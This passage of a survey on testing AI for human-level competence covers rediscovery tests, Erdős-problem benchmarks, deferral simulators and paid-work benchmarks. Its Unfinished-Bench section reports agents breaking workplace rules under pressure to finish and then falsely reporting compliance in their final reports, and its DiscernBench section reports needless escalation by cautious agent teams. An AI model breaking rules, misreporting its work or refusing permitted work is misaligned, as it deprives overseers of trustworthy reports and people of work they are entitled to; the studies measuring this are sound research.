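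The starlight figure is a particularly good check with a 1911 cutoff. Einstein published a calculation that year that gave only the Newtonian amount, which is half the correct value, so a system that copied it from its training data would be wrong. Judges could require a theory that predicts both numbers without being tuned to fit them, and accept any mathematical form that gives the same predictions.

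A system trained on work published up to the end of 1911 would start with several of general relativity's main ideas. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, and Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses general relativity to distinguish deducing consequences from the "jump" that produces new premises, and argues that language models lack a mechanism for the jump. A 1911 cutoff would test only the part of the jump that Einstein had not yet made. Reaching general relativity from a 1904 cutoff would be much harder.

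Elon Musk objected that matching Einstein would show superintelligence rather than AGI, NewsNowGR reports. He is right if a system must pass the test to count as having human-level competence, since nearly every physicist of 1911 would have failed it. Hassabis, however, presents invention as one of several missing abilities and also wants an AGI to perform consistently on all cognitive tasks. On that view, rediscovering general relativity would demonstrate one of those abilities but would not show whether the system could do other cognitive work, such as accounting.

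### Models trained only on old text

Researchers have begun to train models on text from before a fixed date. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. According to *Time Machine Experiments*, its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1930. They used conventional software to turn scanned pages into text, because newer AI-based tools can insert present-day facts into old documents.

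*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM and describes two checks for leakage, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One measures how poorly the model predicts a description of each event, in bits per byte of text. For models with a fixed cutoff, this figure begins to rise around the cutoff date and is higher afterwards, as expected if their training data doesn't cover later events. The other check asks questions about the events, and a correct answer about something after the cutoff suggests a leak.

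The models generally passed, but the paper acknowledges that this cannot rule out leakage. Even a correct answer about an earlier event may come from a modern account that got into the training text. Rediscovery tests are also more sensitive to leakage than these checks. A few stray paragraphs on curved spacetime would barely change the average over 2,344 events, but they could give the system the main idea of general relativity.

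Michael Hla built a model specifically to test whether it could rediscover known physics. According to AI Productivity, the model has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, with references to Einstein, relativity and quantum mechanics filtered out. Hla then trained it further on some 2,600 physics texts from the period and about 53,000 question-and-answer pairs. To test it, Hla presented experimental observations of the kind that led physicists to quantum theory.

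The design shows how much help a model can get even when no later document leaks into its training data. Hla chose physics for the extra training and picked out observations now known to be important, whereas a physicist in 1899 had to pick them out from many other unexplained results. The question-and-answer pairs could also leak later knowledge if a modern model, or a person with modern knowledge, helps to write them.

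Failure would be just as hard to interpret, because these models are small compared with the leading ones and the amount of surviving old text limits how far anyone can scale them up. If a 3.3-billion-parameter model fails to discover quantum theory, a model a thousand times larger might still succeed. The tested model is also not the one a developer sells, so a success would show at most that a training method can produce discoveries. A buyer would have to infer that the commercial model, trained by a similar method on different text, can do the same.

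### Unsolved problems

A test on an unsolved problem needs no retraining, because there is no finished solution to leak into the training data. In 2026 AI systems solved several such problems in mathematics, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls these results an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions. The results are little evidence of how often AI systems succeed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By January 2026, 1% to 2% of those attempts had succeeded, mostly on easier problems.

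The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that the cost and the amount of human guidance are often unknown. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set out to measure success under fixed conditions. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures from the 652 still open in August 2026. He looked for those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and included only those for which a human solution would deserve publication in a high-level journal.

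Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no human help or internet access, but it can search an offline collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so the test needs no judges. A false conjecture is still a fair task because the model can disprove it.

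The research organisation Epoch AI published the first results in September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 (3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during this run, which Erdős had posed as a teenager in 1931. But Adamczewski and Bloom had tracked Astra's spending at another model's prices, and they stopped counting this solution when they recalculated its cost as $405.

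Epoch AI also made additional attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Over all attempts Astra solved five conjectures:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

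Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all attempts at more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each conjecture solved. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each conjecture solved. Astra's 3% is therefore a result for a particular budget, and someone who heard only about the five solutions would badly overestimate its chance of solving the next problem. But Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt, so those solutions were not luck.

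By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. They don't count towards any model's score because they did not follow the benchmark's rules. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* credits an unreleased OpenAI model with solving the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations and then several hundred other open problems. To turn such a total into a success rate, a reader needs to know how many problems the model tried.

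The published solutions will also leak into later training data, so Epoch AI plans to drop any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. As of 29 October this was unnecessary, because the latest published cutoff among the models it had tested was June. The easier conjectures will drop out first, so later models will face a smaller and harder set.

Running several models on the same problems also shows whether a new model is better. In May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected that a claim of progress needs a control, and noted that a mathematician had since got the same result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already public. This is suggestive, but the mathematician knew by then that the conjecture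 was false. Erdős had believed it was true, so knowing this could have saved the model a long search for a proof.

A low score on the Erdős set is weak evidence against general competence. Most of the 68 conjectures had gone unsolved for decades, and a typical professional mathematician with three days would probably solve none. Writing a proof in Lean adds to the difficulty. The disproof of the distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. A model might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

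A high score would show exceptional ability in a narrow field. Epoch AI warns against treating the set as a sample of all mathematics, and seven of the conjectures concern a single kind of number set, so one new idea might solve them all. The benchmark also requires limited agency, between low and medium in Hawkins's terms, because it states each conjecture exactly but gives no hint of what the solution should contain. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that it measures the ability to solve problems rather than find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) is often much harder for him than proving them.

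### Finished work that nobody has published

Testers can also use research that people have completed but not yet published. The answers are unlikely to be in any training data, and testers know that people can solve the problems. This makes such research a better test of a claim of human-level competence than problems that no one has solved.

First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, tested five systems in October on ten research problems whose known solutions ran to at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human input. Thirty expert reviewers graded anonymised solutions for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work, and a wrong answer scored worse than no answer. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven problems for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights are public, made major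 errors in every submission.

Astra solved seven of the ten First Proof problems but only two of the 68 in the Erdős set, and the two sets differ greatly. The First Proof problems had short solutions that a person had already found, and the systems did not have to write in Lean. Ten out of ten would also be an unfair human score to compare with Astra's, because each problem had been solved by someone who was working on it. A mathematician from another field might solve very few of the ten in a day. First Proof could measure a fairer human score by giving such mathematicians the same problems and time limit.

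AI systems have done worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

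This test is closer to a professional researcher's work than the mathematics tests are, because the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question. But it covered only two papers, and a system that succeeded on three out of four such questions would fail both about 6% of the time. The graders also knew which work came from the agents and had spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. A rejection would be more convincing if outside reviewers graded the human and machine versions without knowing which was which. Both models also predate GPT-6 Astra, so the result is a poor guide to what the newest systems can do.

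### Dividing the credit

In all these tests the system works alone. Most announced discoveries also involve people, which makes it hard to tell whose competence the result demonstrates. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that he worked on it extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens of computation that OpenAI provided. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the perseverance behind it. Another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, pointed out problems that he attributed to the AI, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt".

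Even if the theory turned out to be right, the paper alone would not show how much Astra had contributed. Chandrasekaran may have chosen the problem, steered the model away from dead ends and recognised which of its suggestions were worth keeping, which would put Astra's part at low agency. He may equally have supplied little more than a topic and encouragement. The token count doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, since it includes abandoned calculations as well as good ideas. It is also unsettled whether the theory is correct, and Science 2.0 argues that any new candidate for quantum gravity still has to be tested against data that nobody has yet collected.

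Checking the output is also part of the work. Sky News Arabia describes an experiment in which a researcher let ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and draft a paper together. The models finished the draft within hours, but people then spent weeks checking its calculations. An employer who counted only the drafting time would think the models had done nearly the whole job.

A complete record of prompts and replies would help divide the credit between the model and the expert, because it shows who first proposed each important step. A stronger check is to give the same starting question to the model again without the expert, and to another expert without the model. If the model often reaches an equivalent result alone, the achievement is good evidence of its own competence, but if it succeeds only with the original expert, the achievement is evidence of the pair's competence.

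## Tests on withheld subjects and on knowing when to defer

Out-of-time tests hide the answers by date. Hawkins also proposes two tests based on more ordinary work. In one, the tester withholds a subject from the training data in one language. In the other, the system processes office cases and should pass a few of them to someone else instead of deciding them itself.

### A textbook on a missing subject

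Data scientists use a held-out-group test when a model will face groups missing from its training data. A bank might fit a credit model without any customers from one region, then test it on customers from that region. Hawkins applies the method to language. A tester could remove chemistry from the Persian training text, leave it in the English text, and ask the system for a chemistry textbook in Persian. In the high-agency version, the tester doesn't name the subject, and the system has to notice that Persian lacks chemistry books before writing one.

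A good textbook would show that the system can transfer knowledge from one language to another and explain it to students, but not that it can master an unfamiliar subject, because it has already read plenty of chemistry in English. To test that, the tester would have to remove chemistry in every language from the training data and then see how well the system learns it from lessons.

Bilingual chemistry teachers could write the same textbook, so they are a suitable comparison group. A tester could commission books from several of them and ask other teachers to grade all the books, including the system's, without knowing who wrote each one. The system would pass if its book scored at least as well as the median human one. One book is only one trial, but the tester can get more trials from a single training run by withholding several subjects.

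The high-agency version also needs a limit on false alarms, because a system that declared every school subject missing would always include the right one. The gap is artificial, since Persian chemistry textbooks exist, and a system that could search the web would rightly conclude that nobody needed another. The tester therefore has to keep the system offline, perhaps with a library catalogue that omits the chemistry books.

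### How well knowledge crosses languages

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment of this kind with individual facts. They took a model trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. From the Persian text they removed every sentence that mentioned any of 437 people, places and other things. The model then had to choose among five completions for Persian sentences about them, such as one about where Albert Einstein died.

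Of the facts the model got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian. A model trained on the full Persian text scored 59.7%, and the original model, which had no Persian training, scored 27.5%. Some of the knowledge, but less than half, transferred from English.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to withhold information. When Oji and colleagues removed only the sentences that contained both the name and the answer, the model scored 48.9%, probably because it pieced facts together from neighbouring sentences. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text had no such effect, so the loss of data did not cause the lower scores. Withholding all of chemistry would be much harder, because recipes, medicine leaflets and news stories contain some of it.

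Transfer also depended on how often the English text mentioned a name. Facts about names with fewer than 1,000 mentions hardly transferred, while the score was around 50% for some of the most common names. A chemistry textbook is therefore an easier target than one on a subject few English texts cover.

The model had only 572 million parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about leading systems. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, compared 20 models, most of them much larger, without withholding anything from the training data. They asked each model each question ten times in the question's source language and ten times in translation, and estimated how much of the success rate carried over. A score of 1 means the model does equally well in both languages.

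A selected group of newer models had a median score of 0.97 on school mathematics and 0.93 on academic multiple-choice questions. Bajpai and colleagues found no comparable progress on facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. On those facts, the average across all models was 0.79 between languages that share a script and 0.62 between languages that don't.

*LiveCLKTBench* (2025) distinguishes the transfer of skills from the transfer of knowledge, and writing a textbook requires both. The results suggest that a recent model would reason about chemistry in Persian nearly as well as in English but might get the less famous facts wrong. The high mathematics scores are weaker evidence than they look, since the models had probably seen mathematics in many of the languages. Bajpai and colleagues also acknowledge that leaked questions could inflate the scores. A tester could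 let the system consult English reference books, as a human author would. Factual recall would then matter less, but the task would be closer to translation.

### Cases that a clerk should not decide

Hawkins's other test is about judging when to act. He observes that people at work tend to make firm decisions only when they are reasonably sure, and otherwise ask for more information or refer the case to a manager. His administrative simulator gives the system a job manual and an inbox of documents to process. In a small share of cases, the manual's rules conflict.

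For example, rule 7 might require the clerk to pay every invoice within five days, while rule 42 requires a director's signature on any invoice above $10,000. If the director is away for two weeks, the clerk can't follow both rules and should refer the invoice to a manager. In other cases a missing document might settle the matter, and the clerk should ask for it.

Hawkins writes three versions of the prompt, which differ in how much they give away:

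| Agency level | What the prompt says | What the system must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Process the inbox by the manual. Watch two named rules for conflicts. Some cases need more information, and others must go to the manager. | Which cases are affected and which response each one needs |
| Medium | Process the inbox by the manual. Watch two named rules for conflicts. | The same, and that it should ask or refer at all |
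| High | Process the inbox by the manual. | The same, and where the rules conflict |

Comparing results across agency levels shows why a system fails. A system that passes at medium agency but fails at high agency can handle a conflict once someone points to the rules but doesn't find it unaided. A system that passes only at low agency may notice conflicts and still decide the cases because nobody has told it not to. The high-agency result matters most to an employer, since a manager who already knew which rules conflicted could rewrite them.

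### Why one accuracy score is not enough

Suppose the simulator contains 1,000 cases, of which 950 have a correct decision under the manual and 50 are unresolvable. A system that never defers can get all 950 right and score 95% without recognising a single conflict. Other systems can reach the same score in very different ways:

| System | Wrong decisions (of 950) | Missed deferrals (of 50) | Needless deferrals (of 950) | Accuracy |
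|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never defers | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Careless | 50 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Overcautious | 0 | 0 | 50 | 95% |
| Always defers | 0 | 0 | 950 | 5% |

The overcautious system gives a manager perhaps a day of extra work. The system that never defers may pay 50 invoices that the company should have held, and nobody will know which ones. An employer would much prefer the first, but the accuracy score doesn't distinguish them.

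A tester should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of error. The limits might be 1% for wrong decisions, 10% for missed deferrals and 5% for needless deferrals, or the error rates of experienced clerks on the same cases. A system that barely met all three could make 9 wrong decisions, miss 5 deferrals and defer 47 cases needlessly. It would pass with an accuracy of 93.9%, which is lower than that of the system that fails because it never defers.

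Fifty unresolvable cases is a small sample. A system that misses 20% of such cases in the long run has about a one in twenty chance of missing five or fewer of the 50. The tester could plant more conflicts, but if half the inbox were unresolvable, the system might learn to expect them. Running more cases while keeping the share of conflicts realistic is better.

### Calibration and the share of cases handled

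A system can stay within such limits more easily if it can identify which of its decisions are likely to be wrong. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. An employer can then choose a confidence level below which the system must defer.

Take a calibrated system that is 99% confident in its decision on 600 of 1,000 cases, 95% confident on 200, 80% confident on 100 and 50% confident on the last 100. Raising the required confidence reduces its error rate, but it also reduces the number of cases it handles:

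| Minimum confidence | Cases handled | Expected errors | Error rate on handled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 86 | 8.6% |
| 80% | 900 | 36 | 4.0% |
| 95% | 800 | 16 | 2.0% |
| 99% | 600 | 6 | 1.0% |

The best minimum confidence depends on what errors and deferrals cost. If a wrong decision costs $100 and a deferral costs $10, the system should decide a case only when its confidence is above 90%, because below that level the expected loss from an error is more than $10. Of the four options in the table, a minimum of 95% is the cheapest, at $3,600. If a wrong decision costs $500, a minimum of 99% is cheaper, even though staff then handle 400 cases.

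A pass condition can, for example, require the system to decide at least 80% of cases and get no more than 2% of those wrong. If the condition limited only the error rate, a system could pass by deciding a few easy cases and deferring on the rest.

Calibration alone is not enough either. The system that never deferred was right 95% of the time, so it could report 95% confidence in every case and be perfectly calibrated. Its confidence would not help identify the 50 unresolvable cases. The tester has to check, using new cases, that confidence is lower on those the system gets wrong. New cases are needed because a change in the mix of cases can make calibration worse.

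### Noticing a problem and deciding anyway

Experiments suggest that models often fail to abstain, or decline to answer, when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, missing details and false premises. Additional training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. This happened even in mathematics and science, the fields that such training targets. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

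One explanation is that the models don't recognise such questions. Another, suggested by *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), is that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still answer it. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and exam-style questions are very different from invoices.

A more recent experiment comes closer to Hawkins's comparison of prompts. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 workplace scenarios set in seven fictional organisations. In each scenario, the agent can complete its task only by breaking a rule. The right course is to do what the rule allows, then stop and report. In one version the user states the rule in the request, and in another the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to.

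On average, the 12 models, all with publicly available weights, broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it and in 32.2% when it was in the document. If a system missed deferrals at the same rates in the simulator, it would miss about 2 of the 50 when the user stated the rule and about 16 when the rule was in the document. A system could therefore pass a test that spells out the rules in the prompt and still be unfit to work from a manual.

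Lee and colleagues also ran every scenario with a harness that told the agent to finish the job and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under this pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. An AI judge examined a sample and found that the agent had written the rule down beforehand in 89% of cases. Any pass mark for deferral should therefore state whether the harness pushes the system to finish.

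Models varied widely around the average. Under pressure to finish, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke document rules in 89.7% of runs, while GLM 5.3 did so in 1.0%. A model could achieve a low rate by doing nothing, so Lee and colleagues added runs in which no rule prohibited the action. GLM 5.3 took the permitted action in 94.3% of those. A system can evidently defer when required without also deferring needlessly, at least in these scenarios. The experiment used a single harness and did not test the proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

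It also gives a reason not to rely on a system's own account of its work. In 60 of the 178 violations that the AI judge examined, the agent wrote in its final report that it had complied. Lee and colleagues scored violations from the work tools' records instead, and a certifier should do the same.

Reminders may not be enough to make a system hand work over to a person. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) studied open-source software projects' rules for contributions made with AI. A general reminder, a quotation of the rule or one round of feedback raised compliance to between 77% and 100% for rules on disclosing AI use and verifying the work. None of the three did much to raise compliance with rules that required the agent to refuse or to hand over to a person. This seems at odds with the low violation rate that Lee and colleagues found for rules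 stated by the user. The tasks may explain the difference, since a coding agent has nothing useful to do when a rule forbids it to contribute at all.

### Deferring too often

A developer could respond to such findings by making its system more cautious, so needless deferrals need their own limit. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) measures them with 600 scenarios drawn from sources such as reports on aviation accidents, shipping accidents and emergencies. In each scenario, a supervisor or colleague makes a request, and the model has to comply, refuse or escalate it to a higher authority. Every request comes in four wordings, three of which add pressure through urgency, authority or conformity. Complying, refusing and escalating are each correct in a third of the cases.

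Eight models working alone chose correctly 59% of the time on average, ranging from 41% to 73%. They needlessly escalated only 3.8% of the cases that called for another response. Sheshanarayana and Magar then had three specialist agents advise on policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight before a final agent decided. Needless escalation rose to 28.3%, and average accuracy fell to 55%. At these rates, needless escalations among the simulator's 950 resolvable cases would rise from 36 to about 270.

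All three specialists were looking for reasons not to comply, so the result does not show that every team of agents would be overcautious. The models were also fairly old, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the strongest. But a low rate of needless escalation was not a sign of good judgement, since two of the smallest models never escalated needlessly when working alone but were only 41% and 44% accurate.

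Sheshanarayana and Magar acknowledge that the boundary between refusing and escalating is partly conventional, because institutions draw it differently. A tester who bases a test on a particular workplace can take the boundary from that workplace's manual. The scenarios also don't let the model ask a question, which is sometimes the correct response in Hawkins's simulator.

### A simulator with real rules

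A test set in an invented office with planted conflicts could be the kind of artificial task that Hawkins criticises. A system might learn to spot contradictions in a manual, as earlier systems learned to play chess, and still do a clerk's job badly.

The reply is that a tester can copy the rules, the documents and the consequences of errors from a real job. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) does much of this. Specialists in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing wrote ten company handbooks by adapting real policies. The paper's 65 tasks each come with their own version of a handbook, between 20 and 124 pages long. An agent works with the company's files, email, chat and other services. In several tasks, the agent should put the matter on hold, notify the person in charge and leave the request undone.

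Of the 824 marking criteria, 592 check that the agent did what the handbook requires and 232 check that it did nothing forbidden. In one task, the agent has to schedule three exit interviews in a calendar that already holds 283 events. The calendar must end up with exactly 286 events, so an agent that adds or deletes anything else fails.

An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. The best of 30 model configurations, which used Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of attempts, and most of the leading configurations passed fewer than 25%. Allowing one failed criterion roughly doubled the leaders' scores. Tasks have nearly 13 criteria on average, so a system that met each one 92% of the time would pass about 36% of attempts if its failures were independent. A claim that a system performs at human level would also require people's pass rate on the same tasks. The results date from July 2026,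 before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

The agents made familiar office mistakes. Some obeyed a plausible request from someone who lacked the authority to make it, and others carried out a required check and then ignored the result. A puzzle about abstract patterns could hardly reveal such errors, which supports the reply to the objection.

The objection still has some force, because realistic documents don't guarantee that a simulator measures the job. The tester can check by giving the simulator to clerks whose work the employer already audits. If clerks who make few mistakes at work don't do better in the simulator than clerks who make many, it isn't measuring how well they do the job.

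Panavas and colleagues offer their simulator for training as well as testing. Their changes to the handbooks prevent a system from relying on remembered rules, but a system trained on the simulator could still learn what kinds of trap to expect. Testers also tend to plant conflicts they can think of, whereas a real manual contains some that nobody has noticed. An employer's closed files are a good source of these, especially cases in which a clerk made a decision and an auditor or an appeal later found that two rules had conflicted.

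## Tests on whole jobs and paid work

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed judging machines by whether they can do entire jobs of every kind. He called this the employment test and wanted it to replace Turing's imitation game. The employment test covers more than an office simulator, which tests some of the duties of one job.

### Nilsson's employment test

Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the terms of Nilsson's test at length. AI programs pass if they can perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform, and the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress towards human level. Nilsson took a sample of 22 jobs from a public list of more than 1,500, including paralegal, financial examiner, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He showed the same sample in a later lecture (Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence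 and Cognitive Science*). He expected some colleagues to call the test far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of those jobs.

According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Turing's test measures whether a machine can pass for a person, while Nilsson cared only whether it can do the useful things people do. A proofreading program therefore gains nothing on Nilsson's test by making typing errors or feigning ignorance, which helped machines in the imitation game.

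Nilsson's fraction counts every job once, so the job of geographer counts as much as that of shop assistant, which far more people do. A collection of 1,500 separate programs, each built for one job, could also score 100%. But Nilsson argues for general-purpose systems that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, and *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopts this as a goal for the field. A tester who shares this goal has to test the same system on every job, with about as much preparation as a new employee gets.

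*What is AGI?* (2013), published by the AI research institute MIRI, points out that Nilsson later relaxed the test to require only the capability to automate a job, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. The relaxed test measures competence separately from cost, law and customers' preferences, but it gives up the simplest evidence of competence, which is an employer paying for the work. MIRI suggests vocational exams instead, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. But such exams work partly because examiners can assume so much about human applicants. A person who passes will probably also remember yesterday's instructions and notice smoke from the engine, whereas a machine might pass and do neither.

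MIRI concedes that no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. The full test compares an AI with a different trained worker in each job, so it demands much more than matching any one human. MIRI defends the test by arguing that an unusually able person might pass nearly all of the exams after a lifetime of training for each, and that an AGI could train much faster.

*Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the employment test covers only visible, paid work. Every job also has subtle parts that nobody notices, and counting how many of the job's tasks a computer can do leaves them out. This is a good argument against judging a job from a list of its tasks, but a weaker one against a trial in the job itself, where the work suffers if nobody does the unnoticed parts. A short trial may still end before the damage shows.

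### What the OpenAI Charter leaves open

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because systems must outperform people, not just do the job acceptably, but more lenient because they must do so in only most of the work.

The Charter does not say whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. The choice can decide the verdict, as in this imaginary economy with five occupations:

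| Occupation | Share of hours worked | Hourly wage | Does the system outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 15% | $60 | Yes |
| Lawyer | 5% | $80 | Yes |
| Proofreader | 2% | $25 | Yes |
| Shop assistant | 40% | $16 | No |
| Cleaner | 38% | $15 | No |

The system outperforms people in 60% of the occupations, which account for 53% of wages but only 22% of hours worked. It is AGI if measured by occupations or wages, but falls far short if measured by hours.

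Another drawback of measuring by wages is that automation can lower them. If a system proofreads for almost nothing, pay for proofreading falls, and so does the share of economic value credited to the system. Testers should therefore set the weights using wages from before automation began to change them.

The word "humans" is just as vague. A system might outperform the median paralegal but not a senior one, and the definition allows either comparison. It is also unclear whether a system outperforms a person if its work is slightly worse but costs a hundredth as much. An employer might well prefer the system because it is cheap, but that preference would not show that it is more competent.

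### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers a wide range of paid work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) explains how OpenAI built it. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, which take a professional about seven hours each on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. Expert graders compare the model's work with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie.

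In February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of the comparisons with professionals and tied 14%, for a total of 74%. A model only as good as the professionals, with the same share of ties, would have won 43%, for a total of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore already ahead of the professionals on these tasks. Someone who took the tasks as a fair sample of economically valuable work could have said that it met the Charter's condition on performance.

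Brand and Burnham expect even very high scores to mean that people will delegate more work and spend more time checking it, much as programmers do now, not that whole professions will be automated. Their reason is that the tasks are self-contained, and the prompt and files supply everything the worker needs and nothing irrelevant.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, claims the lead in professional work, but its results tables don't include GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that compares AI models, runs its own version of the benchmark and rated Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer Sol's work to Astra's about 56% of the time. Astra may have stopped work too early, as it took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

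Newer models have since moved ahead. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866 points, followed by two October releases, Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1,857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,856). Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, had 1,830. The margins of error are about 25 points either way, so the order at the top is uncertain. No OpenAI model was among the top 15 entries. The ratings compare models only with one another, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600, so they show which models are better at these tasks but not whether any of them is as good as a professional.

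### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses 240 finished projects that clients had paid for. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected them from freelancers on Upwork. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 23 fields of work among them. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of their features, and another wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

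The AI system gets the client's brief and files, and human graders compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a paying client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 of 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. These results don't include GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2.

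The set-up was generous, giving systems up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. If it always spent the full amount, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with the average of about $600 that clients paid. Someone would also have to identify the 38 acceptable projects among the 240.

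In February 2026 the best score on GDPval was 74% and the best on the RLI was 4%, though both are meant to measure economically valuable work. The RLI includes only projects that graders can judge by looking or listening, so it has a lot of design, animation and audio work, which models do badly. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. Neither score is a good estimate of how well models do at work in general. The longest RLI projects weren't the hardest for models, so a time horizon describes these results poorly.

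The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human graders with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent until its verdicts on older models agreed overall with the human ones, then applied it to two newer models. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human graders had accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. One reason is that a grader has to open the files and use the software competently. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a grader could see only by opening it.

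### Two workplace benchmarks and their scoring

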